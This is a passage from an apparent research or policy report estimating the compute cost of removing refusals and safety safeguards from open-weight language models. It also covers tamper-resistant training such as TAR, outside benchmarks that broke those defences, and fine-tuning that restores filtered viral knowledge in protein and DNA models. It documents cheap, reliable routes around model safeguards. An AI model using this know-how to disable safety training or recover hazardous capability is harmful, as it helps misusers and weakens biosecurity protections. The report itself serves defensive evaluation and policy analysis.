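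Feng and colleagues tested this more directly by rewriting exam questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as openly malicious requests with the same correct answers. The unmodified 7-billion-parameter model scored 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must have refused many questions. After less than two GPU-hours of training, the best version scored 65%. Such a short run could hardly have taught the model that much science, so it probably had most of the knowledge already.

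The price depends little on how dangerous the knowledge is or how much the developer spent on safety, because the number of training tokens stays small either way. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion parameters at a time, so it needs less than half as much compute per token as a 70-billion-parameter model. Its higher price therefore comes largely from the machines needed to hold it in memory.

### Are stripped models worse?

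When refusals are removed well, the model's scores on general exams show little damage, though the exams may not be sensitive enough to detect it. This gives little support to the common objection that the low compute cost is misleading because the resulting model is damaged. Young cites an experiment in which a model with its refusals removed complied with unsafe requests 47% of the time, up from 10%, while its score on a security task barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.50. In another study that Young cites, coding models with their refusals removed agreed to insert security flaws into software, but how often they succeeded depended on their size. Neither result shows much damage, but they do show that a model willing to carry out a harmful request is not necessarily able to do it.

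Removing refusals can also change how a model behaves on tasks it wouldn't refuse. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original models from two families with "abliterated" versions, whose weights had been edited directly to remove refusals. The models did a decision task that contained nothing to refuse, and the originals made 10,800 decisions without refusing once. The abliterated versions were more optimistic, gave longer justifications and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Their stated confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. A model that expresses less doubt could be a drawback for a misuser who can't check its answers, because its mistakes would be harder to spot.

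Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, included two stripped models in the 2026 pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. The pilot graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The stripped models, both published by third parties, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Removing their refusals had clearly not damaged them so much that they couldn't respond, although a compliance rate doesn't measure whether the answers were correct.

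The other models were not very strict. Across all 27, only 57% of answers were full refusals, and another 15% began with a warning and then gave the content anyway. Models complied 17% of the time when the testers stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when they presented the same request as research. Each request was a single message, and the testers did not try again after a refusal. A misuser can therefore get quite a lot from an unmodified model by lying about the reason, which takes no compute, so removing refusals adds less risk than a fall from 100% to 5% suggests.

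The objection partly holds for careless work, such as the version that lost more than half of its mathematics score. But a person can test the result and try again for another $7, or download a version that others have already tested.

### Newer and larger models

Developers may be getting better at making refusals harder to remove. Young tested this on five pairs of older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters each. Young gave each model the same nominal budget for refusal removal and counted the refusals that remained on 972 harmful requests. With established techniques, the newer models' remaining refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than those of the older models. With a newer technique, they ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher.

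Young expected the newer model of each pair to be harder to strip of refusals, but the results did not consistently support this. Only one increase, for the OLMo pair with the established techniques, clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. The study used a fixed budget, so it can't show how much refusal would remain after a more persistent effort.

Repeated attempts to remove refusals cost little for small models. The cost of stripping the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 would have to rise 4,000-fold to reach $10,000, roughly the point at which a research grant might start to matter to an individual. For Kimi K2.5, a 20-fold rise would reach that amount, if the $500 figure is right. The argument that removal is cheap therefore has much less room for error with the largest models, which also have the fewest measurements.

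Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as its predecessors. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes that test AI models. At that point, no one had publicly measured how well its refusals would survive attempts to remove them. If the cost of removal rose in proportion to the total number of parameters, it would be under $1,500 for Kimi K3, but that is a guess from one second-hand figure.

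Before releasing a model, a developer could try to remove its refusals and publish how much compute that took. OpenAI did something close to this with gpt-oss, and reported refusals near zero after its own fine-tuning. Few other developers of large open-weight models seem to have done the same.

### The prices compared

None of the dollar figures below clearly includes labour. An asterisk marks a figure converted from GPU-hours at $4 per hour, whatever the processor. The last row gives the cost of training a base model to follow instructions, for comparison.

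| Model | Parameters | Year of study | GPU-hours | Dollars | Labour included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat (Lermen and colleagues) | 70 billion | 2023 | Not stated; one GPU | Under $200, including data | No |
| Llama 3 (Volkov) | 8 billion | 2024 | 0.08 (A100) | Under $0.50 | No |
| Llama 3 (Volkov) | 70 billion | 2024 | 0.75 (A100) | Under $2.50 | No |
| Qwen2.5 (Feng and colleagues) | 3 billion | 2026 | 1.00–1.33 (H200) | $4–5* | No |
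| Qwen2.5 (Feng and colleagues) | 7 billion | 2026 | 1.50–1.67 (H200) | $6–7* | No |
| Ministral (Feng and colleagues) | 8 billion | 2026 | 1.83 (H200) | $7* | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (independent evaluation, second-hand figures) | About 1 trillion | 2026 | Not known | Under $500 | Probably not; about ten hours of work |
| Kimi K2 and 23 others (Hadetskyi and colleagues) | 0.6 billion to 1 trillion | 2026 | About 600 in total (H200) | $2,400* in total | No |
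| Base models trained to follow instructions (Feng and colleagues) | 7–13 billion | 2026 | 500–2,560 (H100 or A100) | $2,000–10,200* | No |

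## Whether safeguards can be made expensive to remove

Removing refusals may be cheap partly because few developers have tried to make it expensive. Casper and colleagues found no mention of training a model to resist tampering in the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025. Some developers may have done this without reporting it, though the low cost of removing refusals suggests that it had little effect. If removing safeguards began to cost thousands of dollars, a compute grant could matter even for removing refusals.

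Tamper-resistant training aims to make harmful fine-tuning fail, or take so long that few people can afford the compute. One approach is to find weights from which harmful training makes almost no progress. Another is to make the model lose its general ability as harmful training restores the hazardous one. Either way, the model should remain good at ordinary work, and users should still be able to fine-tune it for harmless purposes, since that is a major reason to publish weights. Replacing a model's weights with random numbers would prevent all misuse but make the model useless, so any test of a safeguard also has to measure how useful the model still is.

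### How TAR is meant to work

One leading method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with full access to the weights but limited compute. They excluded attackers who could use a large fraction of the original pretraining compute, because those attackers could train a model with no safeguards.

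The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge this is unlearning, which is further training meant to make a finished model lose its grasp of a chosen subject. The developer then repeats a loop:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much of the hazardous ability has come back.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would recover less.
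4. Adjust them as well to preserve performance on ordinary text.

In simplified form, the loop searches for weights that minimise this sum:

**a × (hazard remaining after a simulated attack) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)**

The developer chooses a and b, which set how much ordinary ability to give up for more resistance.

The choice of score for the simulated attacks made a large difference. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to maximise the attacked copy's prediction errors, but the errors rose for only the first few steps of an attack and then fell again. (A step is one update of the weights, made after the model processes a small batch of text.) They had more success with a score that favoured predictions spread over many possible next words. The predictions eventually stayed spread out through the whole simulated attack.

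TAR was tested on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Guessing scores 25%. The unprotected model scored 70.5% on the biology questions, and TAR reduced this to 28%. After 26 different fine-tuning attacks, typically 500 steps long, the TAR model's average was 35%. An earlier unlearning method started nearly as low, at 31%, but its average rose to 65% after the attacks. TAR's averages after the attacks were lower still on chemistry and cybersecurity, at 27% and 29%.

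The protected models also scored an average of 10.6 percentage points lower on exam questions about other subjects. TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals than at restricting knowledge. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 64% of the time with the TAR model, compared with 72.5% with the ordinary model.

A US programme funded by the National Science Foundation provided some of the computing for this work, which is one of the main attempts to make open-weight models harder to misuse.

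### What outside testers found

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, using the models their developers had released and only the kinds of attack each defence was meant to withstand. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues ran the same test five times, with only random variation between runs, the worst run sometimes left the model almost as harmful as the version with no defence. TAR's safeguard on biological knowledge also failed in some repeated runs, and other small changes to the tests weakened the defences further.

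Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may still require more effort from some attackers and that better versions may be possible. They mainly ask for narrower claims, like the ratings for household safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The claims for TAR later became narrower. Qi and colleagues quote the 2024 version of the paper as claiming resistance to 28 attackers and up to 5,000 steps. A revised version, which cites their critique, claims resistance to 26 attackers and "hundreds of steps".

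Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test, *TAMPERBENCH*, first released in February 2026. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had added defences. Two of the nine were harmless fine-tuning, included because ordinary users can weaken safeguards by accident. For each model and each kind of tampering, Hossain and colleagues ran an automatic search over 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general exam by no more than a tenth.

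All 21 models tested scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures whether a model complies with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers are. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90.

TAR lowered the worst score for its Llama 3 model from 0.88 to about 0.76. But the TAR model had lost much of its ability before anyone tampered with it. It scored about 18% on the general exam, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Badly formatted answers accounted for 8 points of the difference, and wrong answers accounted for the rest.

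Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models. Four of the defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two models with safety or instruction training. Two others cut the Llama models' exam scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, but average harmfulness stayed at 0.70 or higher. The seventh, TAR, made a small difference on one model and none on the other two.

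Defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack. After Hossain and colleagues tuned one of them, Booster, against that attack, it cut the harmfulness score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither Booster nor TAR kept the score below 0.82. So these defences may prevent some accidental damage or stop someone who gives up early, but they don't stop a persistent attacker.

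*TAMPERBENCH* measured refusals, so it provides little evidence about hazardous knowledge, which TAR had protected better. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) tested biological knowledge in *TAMPERTEST*. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps, measuring safety and general ability every 100 steps. Safety was the share of WMDP biology questions that a model got wrong. They multiplied the two measures, so a model had to do well on both to score highly. TAR came last because its general ability had fallen to 0.14 out of 1, although its safety score was 0.92. That safety score implies that it answered only 8% of the biology questions correctly, far fewer than guessing would give, so it had probably stopped producing usable answers. Each test had only 100 questions, but the two groups found the same weakness independently.

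Larger models don't seem safer. In preliminary runs by Hossain and colleagues, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached harmfulness scores of 0.86 to 0.93.

### Why a single test misleads

A defence can pass one test and fail a slightly different one because fine-tuning has many settings, and developers can train against only a sample of them. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance varied when attacks differed from those they had simulated. A fixed test covers one combination of settings, but an attacker can keep trying others. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 40 attempts would be 98.5%.

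Averages hide the same problem. An attacker would use whichever of the 26 attacks worked best, so the average of 35%, which looks close to guessing, understates what an attacker could achieve.

Searching can also add little to the cost when each run is inexpensive. Some of Feng and colleagues' runs on a small model cost about $7 each, so 40 such runs would cost $280.

Evaluating defences takes far more compute than breaking one. The main experiment in *TAMPERBENCH* took roughly 7,500 runs to cover 21 models, nine kinds of tampering and 40 combinations of settings. Hossain and colleagues ran their experiments on the Center for AI Safety's cluster, and the governments of Canada and Ontario helped fund the project's resources. This supports the argument that subsidised compute helps defensive research more than it helps misuse, at least for refusals.

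### The state of the problem in 2026

Developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples of harmful fine-tuning. According to a March 2026 review by Casper and colleagues, outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

A few hundred training steps cost very little. The 500-step runs by Dahlgren and Muhamed processed about 8 million tokens each. On a model with 8 billion parameters, at the 34% utilisation and $4 an hour assumed earlier, such a run costs about $1.30. Even if the original claim of 5,000 steps for TAR had held up, that many steps would cost about $13. Some tests of TAR used batches eight times as large, which would raise the cost to about $100. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that an attack lasting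 thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether finding suitable training data would be a bigger obstacle.

These conversions also show that steps are a poor unit, because the compute per step depends on the size of the model and the amount of text in each batch. Two defences that withstand 500 steps may therefore take very different amounts of compute to remove. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as possible measures of an attack and call the lack of a common approach an open problem, but they don't specify what a test must report about the attacker's budget. To judge whether a subsidy matters, a test would need to report at least the GPU-hours used, including those spent on failed attempts, and the hours of skilled work.

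Making fine-tuning expensive might not be enough to protect safeguards. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run their own copy of a model can get around some safeguards without changing its weights, at much lower cost.

Casper and colleagues suggest that tamper-resistant training might work better if developers ran it for longer or during pretraining. They also warn that training a finished model may never be able to deeply remove some kinds of knowledge. Companies currently have little incentive to investigate, since the research is risky and any safeguard will resist only a limited amount of tampering.

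### Removing a capability before release

Developers could instead arrange pretraining so that they can cut a capability out of the finished model, as Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. A company that wants only some customers to have a capability could then produce both versions in one pretraining run, whereas with data filtering it must train a separate model for those customers.

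Each layer of the model has a large shared part and a small extra module for each sensitive subject. Training on virology papers, for example, always updates the virology module but updates the shared part on only some batches. During training on general text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes active, so the shared part learns to work with or without it. Most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. The developer can delete that module from the published weights and keep it in a private version for approved users.

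Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised skill. The results closely matched those of five separately trained models, with a fifth of the training compute. The method also worked better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels. In that case, the filtered models learned the excluded subjects as well as an ordinary model does with 85% of its training compute, compared with 60% for the modular model after deletion. This could be an advantage because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

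After deletion, the modular model resisted fine-tuning about as well as the filtered models and much better than a model that had gone through unlearning. But the attacker had only about half a million tokens on each subject. One pass through that much text on the largest model, with 5 billion parameters, would take an H100 about 45 seconds and cost five cents. Roland and colleagues describe this as a limited attacker and expect partial recovery with substantially more data or compute, even from filtered models.

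Larger models resisted fine-tuning more, but they were also trained on more data while the attacker's budget stayed at half a million tokens, so part of the improvement may come from a relatively weaker attack. Roland and colleagues trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and they measured how well the models predicted specialised text instead of testing them on dangerous tasks. They don't know whether the separation would survive the instruction and safety training that follows pretraining. A hazardous skill that overlaps heavily with a useful one may also be impossible to separate cleanly.

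If the method works at larger scale, someone trying to misuse the model would have to teach it the missing subject again instead of just removing its refusals.

### How costly a safeguard would have to be

At $4 an H100-hour, a safeguard that costs $1,000 to remove must withstand 250 H100-hours of work, including failed attempts. The table gives the equivalents for higher removal costs. Its token counts are for a 70-billion-parameter model at 34% utilisation, and it compares each cost with the $2.50 that Volkov spent removing the safeguards from a Llama 3 model of that size.

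| Cost of removal | H100-hours | Time on eight H100s | Training tokens | Increase over $2.50 | Would a subsidy change who can pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 250 | 31 hours | 0.7 billion | 400 times | Hardly |
| $100,000 | 25,000 | 130 days | 72 billion | 40,000 times | Yes, for most individuals and small groups |
| $1 million | 250,000 | 3.6 years | 720 billion | 400,000 times | Yes, but only if the grant is very large |

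At $1,000, nearly anyone with the skill to do the work can also pay for it. At around $10,000, a subsidy probably begins to change who can pay, and by $100,000 it clearly does, because most individuals can't spend that much on compute, though a company or a successful criminal group might be able to. At $1 million, a grant could in principle help still more people, but only if it covered most of the bill. Governments with serious weapons programmes could pay any of these prices themselves.

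In outside tests on small models, no defence applied after pretraining has raised the cost of removing safeguards to anywhere near $1,000. Trillion-parameter models start much closer to that figure, since removing the safeguards from Kimi K2.5 reportedly cost under $500, which would only have to roughly double.

Making a safeguard more expensive to remove also adds little protection once removal costs more than the cheapest substitute for the protected model. If the developer publishes the base model too, a misuser can train it to follow instructions for perhaps $2,000 to $10,000 at small sizes, so a safeguard on the finished version that costs $100,000 to remove would be mostly wasted. An equally capable model from a less careful developer would have the same effect. The cost of pretraining sets another limit. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would cost about $1.6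 million at the same rate, so spending $1 million to remove a safeguard would cost nearly two-thirds as much as training the model again. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it would cost about 7% as much, which leaves more room for an expensive safeguard.

Because one person can remove a safeguard and publish the result, the safeguard has to withstand the best-funded person or group willing to share the weights. That could be a hobbyist group or a security company with no harmful purpose. A subsidy could do the most damage if it paid for the first removal, even if the grantee were an honest researcher testing the defence. A programme could reduce this risk by requiring such grantees to keep the modified weights private, as Lermen and colleagues chose to do with Llama 2.

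## What it costs to restore or add hazardous knowledge

Data filtering leaves a model without the hazardous knowledge, so a misuser has to teach it the missing subject, which should take more compute than just removing its refusals.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested how quickly fine-tuning restores or adds knowledge in language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small show too little dangerous ability to measure, so the researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They filtered medical content from some models' pretraining data and applied unlearning to others pretrained without a filter. When they fine-tuned both kinds on medical text, the unlearned models' prediction errors fell steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually. At 1.8 billion parameters, the most strictly filtered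 model needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned model to match an ordinary one. This is what one would expect if unlearning mostly hides knowledge and filtering prevents models from learning it.

### Filtering a language model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering pretraining data to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtering and some without. The filter first checked each document for words on a list, and a small classifier then judged any document containing at least two of them. More than 90% of documents didn't need the classifier, so filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. A stricter version removed every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

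The standard test for this knowledge is the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice exam that Tamirisa and colleagues used for TAR. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone and ran a second test that never showed the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

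O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. They report that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly broke the defences added after pretraining. Someone who fine-tunes a filtered model for a harmless purpose is therefore unlikely to undo the filter by accident.

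A run of 10,000 steps costs very little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run takes about 10 H200-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour. The formula from the first section gives a nearly identical 12.6 exaFLOP, or about 10 H100-hours at 34% utilisation. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost at about $200 without showing the calculation. O'Brien and colleagues did four runs, which together would cost about $170, so the $200 may cover all four.

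Neither figure is clearly the cost of full recovery. Maiwald and colleagues treat $50 as enough to reverse the safeguard, but O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 10,000 steps and describe their models as resistant up to that point. Full recovery may take more steps, but even ten times as many would cost only $500. O'Brien and colleagues also say that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more for very little money.

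Users can also get around the filter without training the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. This probably helps a misuser less than it seems to, since someone who can find the right passage could also read it.

The experiment is also limited because its models had no instruction training and were weaker than other open-weight models of their size. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and these were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. Harmful behaviour doesn't depend on a small set of facts, so leaving out some documents may not prevent it.

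### The protein-model study

Maiwald and colleagues, a group led from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, measured recovery in several sizes of protein language model, a type of biological foundation model. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the model learns by predicting hidden amino acids in the chain.

They used a widely used design called ESM-2 and pretrained models with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, using a British public supercomputer. Each model processed about 315 billion tokens, drawn from roughly 50 million proteins. Four filters removed progressively less:

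- Tier 0 removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, 4.8% of the proteins.
- Tier 1 removed all viral proteins, 0.88%.
- Tier 2 removed proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, 0.26%.
- Tier 3 removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11%.

The group used two narrower tiers, one of them made up of viruses on government control lists, only to sort the test results. Because pretraining is expensive, it trained only three versions of the largest model: unfiltered, tier 0 and tier 1.

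Filtering did the most damage to the largest models. On the basic task of predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins, tier 1 raised the average error by 0.006 nats (a unit of prediction error) at 8 million parameters and by 0.173 at 3 billion. The second test compared the models' rankings of mutations, by their effect on a protein, with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Filtering lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion, with no clear effect on smaller models. The filtered models also became slightly worse at predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch.

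Performance on non-viral proteins hardly changed. Unfiltered models were much better at viral proteins at larger sizes, but the filtered models missed most of that improvement. From the smallest to the largest size, the tier-1 models gained 36% as much as the unfiltered models in predicting viral mutations, and 99% as much in predicting non-viral ones.

The damage was concentrated in one family of viruses, which accounted for about 78% of the added prediction error in the largest tier-1 model. It was also the only family for which the group could be confident that mutation predictions got worse. At 650 million parameters, tier 0 removed 42 times as many proteins as tier 3 but did only 1.6 times as much damage.

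Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. The largest model cost the most, taking 14 to 24 exaFLOP to regain its ability to predict viral proteins. At 34% utilisation and $4 an hour, that is 12 to 20 H100-hours, or $47 to $79. The range is wide because the group scored this model at only four points during the run. Its mutation predictions recovered sooner, for $16 to $23.

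The $47 to $79 figure covers viruses that infect bacteria and viruses that nobody has classified, which are not the ones that most worry biosecurity experts. In a model with 650 million parameters, these viruses cost $14 to $15 to recover, while the viruses on control lists cost $4 to $6. The $47 to $79 figure may therefore overstate the cost of recovering the more dangerous material.

Pretraining the 3-billion-parameter model from scratch would cost about $19,000 at the same rate. Someone who has the data would therefore need to spend at most that much to get around even a perfect filter.

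At 650 million parameters, recovery raised the error on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, which is more than the filter had caused but less than a tenth of the viral gap that the training closed. When the group trained the recovered 3-billion-parameter model further on laboratory measurements, its correlation ended within 0.001 of the unfiltered model's on viral proteins and within 0.005 on the others. Recovery therefore seems to have restored a useful ability as well as a test score.

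The group trained each model only once and used a single design, which is relatively weak on viral proteins. Pretraining stopped at less than a third of the steps used for the original ESM-2 models. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing at that point, so longer pretraining would probably have made the filter look more effective. But the group tried only full fine-tuning, and cheaper methods may exist. The prices leave out the cost of finding and preparing the data.

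### Evo 2 and what perplexity measures

Evo 2 is an open-weight model that processes DNA instead of protein sequences. It comes in versions with 1, 7 and 40 billion parameters, and its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data. Two groups have fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version to test how well this exclusion holds up.

Their main measure is perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next letter in a sequence. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model always predicts the next letter correctly and with certainty. DNA has four letters, so a model that gives each one equal probability has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity on viral genomes means that the model has learned regularities in them, but not that it can design a working virus, let alone a dangerous one.

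In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on groups of related viruses, holding back one species from each. After 0.72 H100-hours, or about $3 of compute, the model's perplexity on the held-back species had fallen to the level of the harmless sequences in its original training data. Leaving one species out of the training data therefore offers little protection if its close relatives are available.

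The result didn't extend far beyond close relatives. When Wei and colleagues held back a whole genus, the level above species, perplexity fell by about 20% in one family of viruses but stayed above the harmless baseline. In another family it did not fall significantly, even though the run was 40 times as long as the one that had worked for a single species.

Learning to predict the effects of mutations took more compute. After 28.9 H100-hours of fine-tuning, or $116, the average correlation between Evo 2's predictions and laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164. This is still low, but close to the correlation for an ESM-2 model trained without a filter. Wei and colleagues also found a correlation of about 0.16 without fine-tuning, by fitting a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal activity, so the filter had apparently left some of this information in place.

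Black, Hanke and colleagues obtained weaker results in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025). They fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans, and trained a control version on viruses that infect bacteria. On 12 genomes that neither version was trained on, median perplexity was 3.83 before fine-tuning, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the version trained on human viruses. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and all three are close to the 4 that random guessing would give. On the genomes used in training, perplexity fell to 2.16, so the model had probably learned much more about those genomes than about human viruses in general.

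Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict which mutations would help an unfamiliar virus evade antibodies. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59 and both comparison versions scored about 0.5. An existing tool built for this task scored 0.8, so the fine-tuned model adds no obvious marginal risk for this use. Black and colleagues had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, which may have lowered its score. They did not publish the GPU-hours.

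Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2, so this study can't show how much ability the filter removed or what performance would count as full recovery.

The table lists a cost wherever a study reports one or its compute figures are enough to estimate one. Dollar costs are calculated at $4 per H100-hour, except in the first row.

| Model | Parameters | Result of fine-tuning | GPU-hours | Dollars |
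|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Longest run tried; full recovery unclear | About 10 (H200) | $50 |
| Protein model (Maiwald and colleagues) | 150 million | Matched unfiltered model in predicting viral proteins | 0.2–0.4 (H100) | $1–1.50 |
| Protein model (Maiwald and colleagues) | 650 million | Same | 3.4–3.8 (H100) | $14–15 |
| Protein model (Maiwald and colleagues) | 3 billion | Same | 12–20 (H100) | $47–79 |
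| Protein model (Maiwald and colleagues) | 3 billion | Matched unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations | 4–6 (H100) | $16–23 |
| Evo 2 (Wei and colleagues) | 7 billion | Perplexity on an unseen species fell to the harmless baseline | 0.72 (H100) | $3 |
| Evo 2 (Wei and colleagues) | 7 billion | Mutation predictions approached an unfiltered protein model's | 28.9 (H100) | $116 |

### Whether larger models are harder to restore

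All these costs are far too low for a subsidy to matter, but the models are small. Leading open-weight language models have more than a hundred times as many parameters as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, so whether a subsidy would matter for them depends largely on how the cost grows with size.

In both studies that varied model size, filtering hurt larger models more. Rathi and Radford expressed the damage as wasted compute. Their strictest filter removed individual words and fragments. With it, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents did much less damage, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about 1/30 of the compute.

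Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining, to recover hazardous knowledge, but Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more.

The results may differ partly because each group measured recovery as a share of a different amount of pretraining. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, as developers usually do, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. Converted back into tokens, the published compute for recovery is roughly 0.3 to 0.4 billion tokens at 150 million parameters, 0.9 to 1.05 billion at 650 million and 0.8 to 1.3 billion at 3 billion. If pretraining data had grown in proportion to model size, it would have grown twentyfold across these three models, while the tokens needed for recovery grew only two- to fivefold. Recovery's share of pretraining would then have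 fallen as models grew, as Rathi and Radford found. This doesn't settle the matter, because a small protein model with less pretraining would also have had a different performance gap to close.

The protein study's token counts also show a clear trend only between the first two of these sizes. The ranges for 650 million and 3 billion parameters overlap, so the number of tokens needed may have stayed the same or fallen between those sizes.

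For the cost of misuse, total compute matters more than the share. In the protein study it clearly rose with size, and one can extend the trend to larger models. **What follows is an extrapolation, not a measurement.** A curve of the form *cost = constant × parameters^k* fits the midpoints for the three sizes best when k is about 1.3. Starting from the middle of the range for the largest model, 19 exaFLOP, the cost for a model with 100 billion parameters would be:

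**19 exaFLOP × (100 billion ÷ 3 billion)^1.3 ≈ 1,800 exaFLOP**

That is about 1,500 H100-hours, or $6,000. It would be the first cost in this section that some individuals might struggle to pay, but a fairly ordinary research grant could cover it.

Three points are a very weak basis for this extrapolation. The curve has two adjustable numbers, so a third point barely tests it, and the points don't lie on a straight line on logarithmic scales. The value of k is about 1.7 between the first two points and just under 1 between the last two. (A k of 1 means that every model size needs the same number of tokens, and a higher k means that larger models need more.) The 100-billion-parameter model would cost about $24,000 if the first slope held and about $1,800 if the second did. Each point also comes from a single training run, and the target is 33 times as large as the largest model tested. The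 points describe protein models and the group of viruses that was most expensive to recover, so a language model that lacks a branch of biology could behave quite differently.

*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, which appeared before the protein study, calculates how large the increase would need to be. In its example, a developer wants the cost of recovery to stay above $10,000 for three years. If better hardware alone makes computing 1.4 times cheaper each year, recovery must cost about $27,000 today. If better algorithms raise the yearly gain to 4.2 times, recovery must cost more than $700,000 today.

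With k at 1.3 and the essay's starting point of $200 for a 7-billion-parameter model, recovery would cost about $4,000 for a 70-billion-parameter model and $80,000 for a 700-billion-parameter one. Only the larger model would meet the easier target, and neither would meet the harder one. If the starting point is $50, recovery would cost about $20,000 for the larger model, which would then miss both targets. The harder target may be too pessimistic, though, because the estimate of algorithmic progress comes from pretraining, and those gains may not carry over to fine-tuning.

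### Whether recovered scores mean recovered hazard

These are the costs of restoring test scores. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet links protein models' scores to biological risk, and they present their results only as evidence of capability. The same caution applies to WMDP, which doesn't test whether anyone could make a weapon.

Wei and colleagues found evidence that perplexity in particular is a poor guide. They tested how well Evo 2's internal activity predicted how lethal different strains of one virus are in mice. The best correlation before fine-tuning was 0.46. Fine-tuning reduced perplexity sharply but improved the correlation by only about 5%. A language model with no training on genomes reached about 0.26 on the same test, so some of the 0.46 probably reflects how easy the test is. Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2's abilities remain limited and are not readily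 exploitable.

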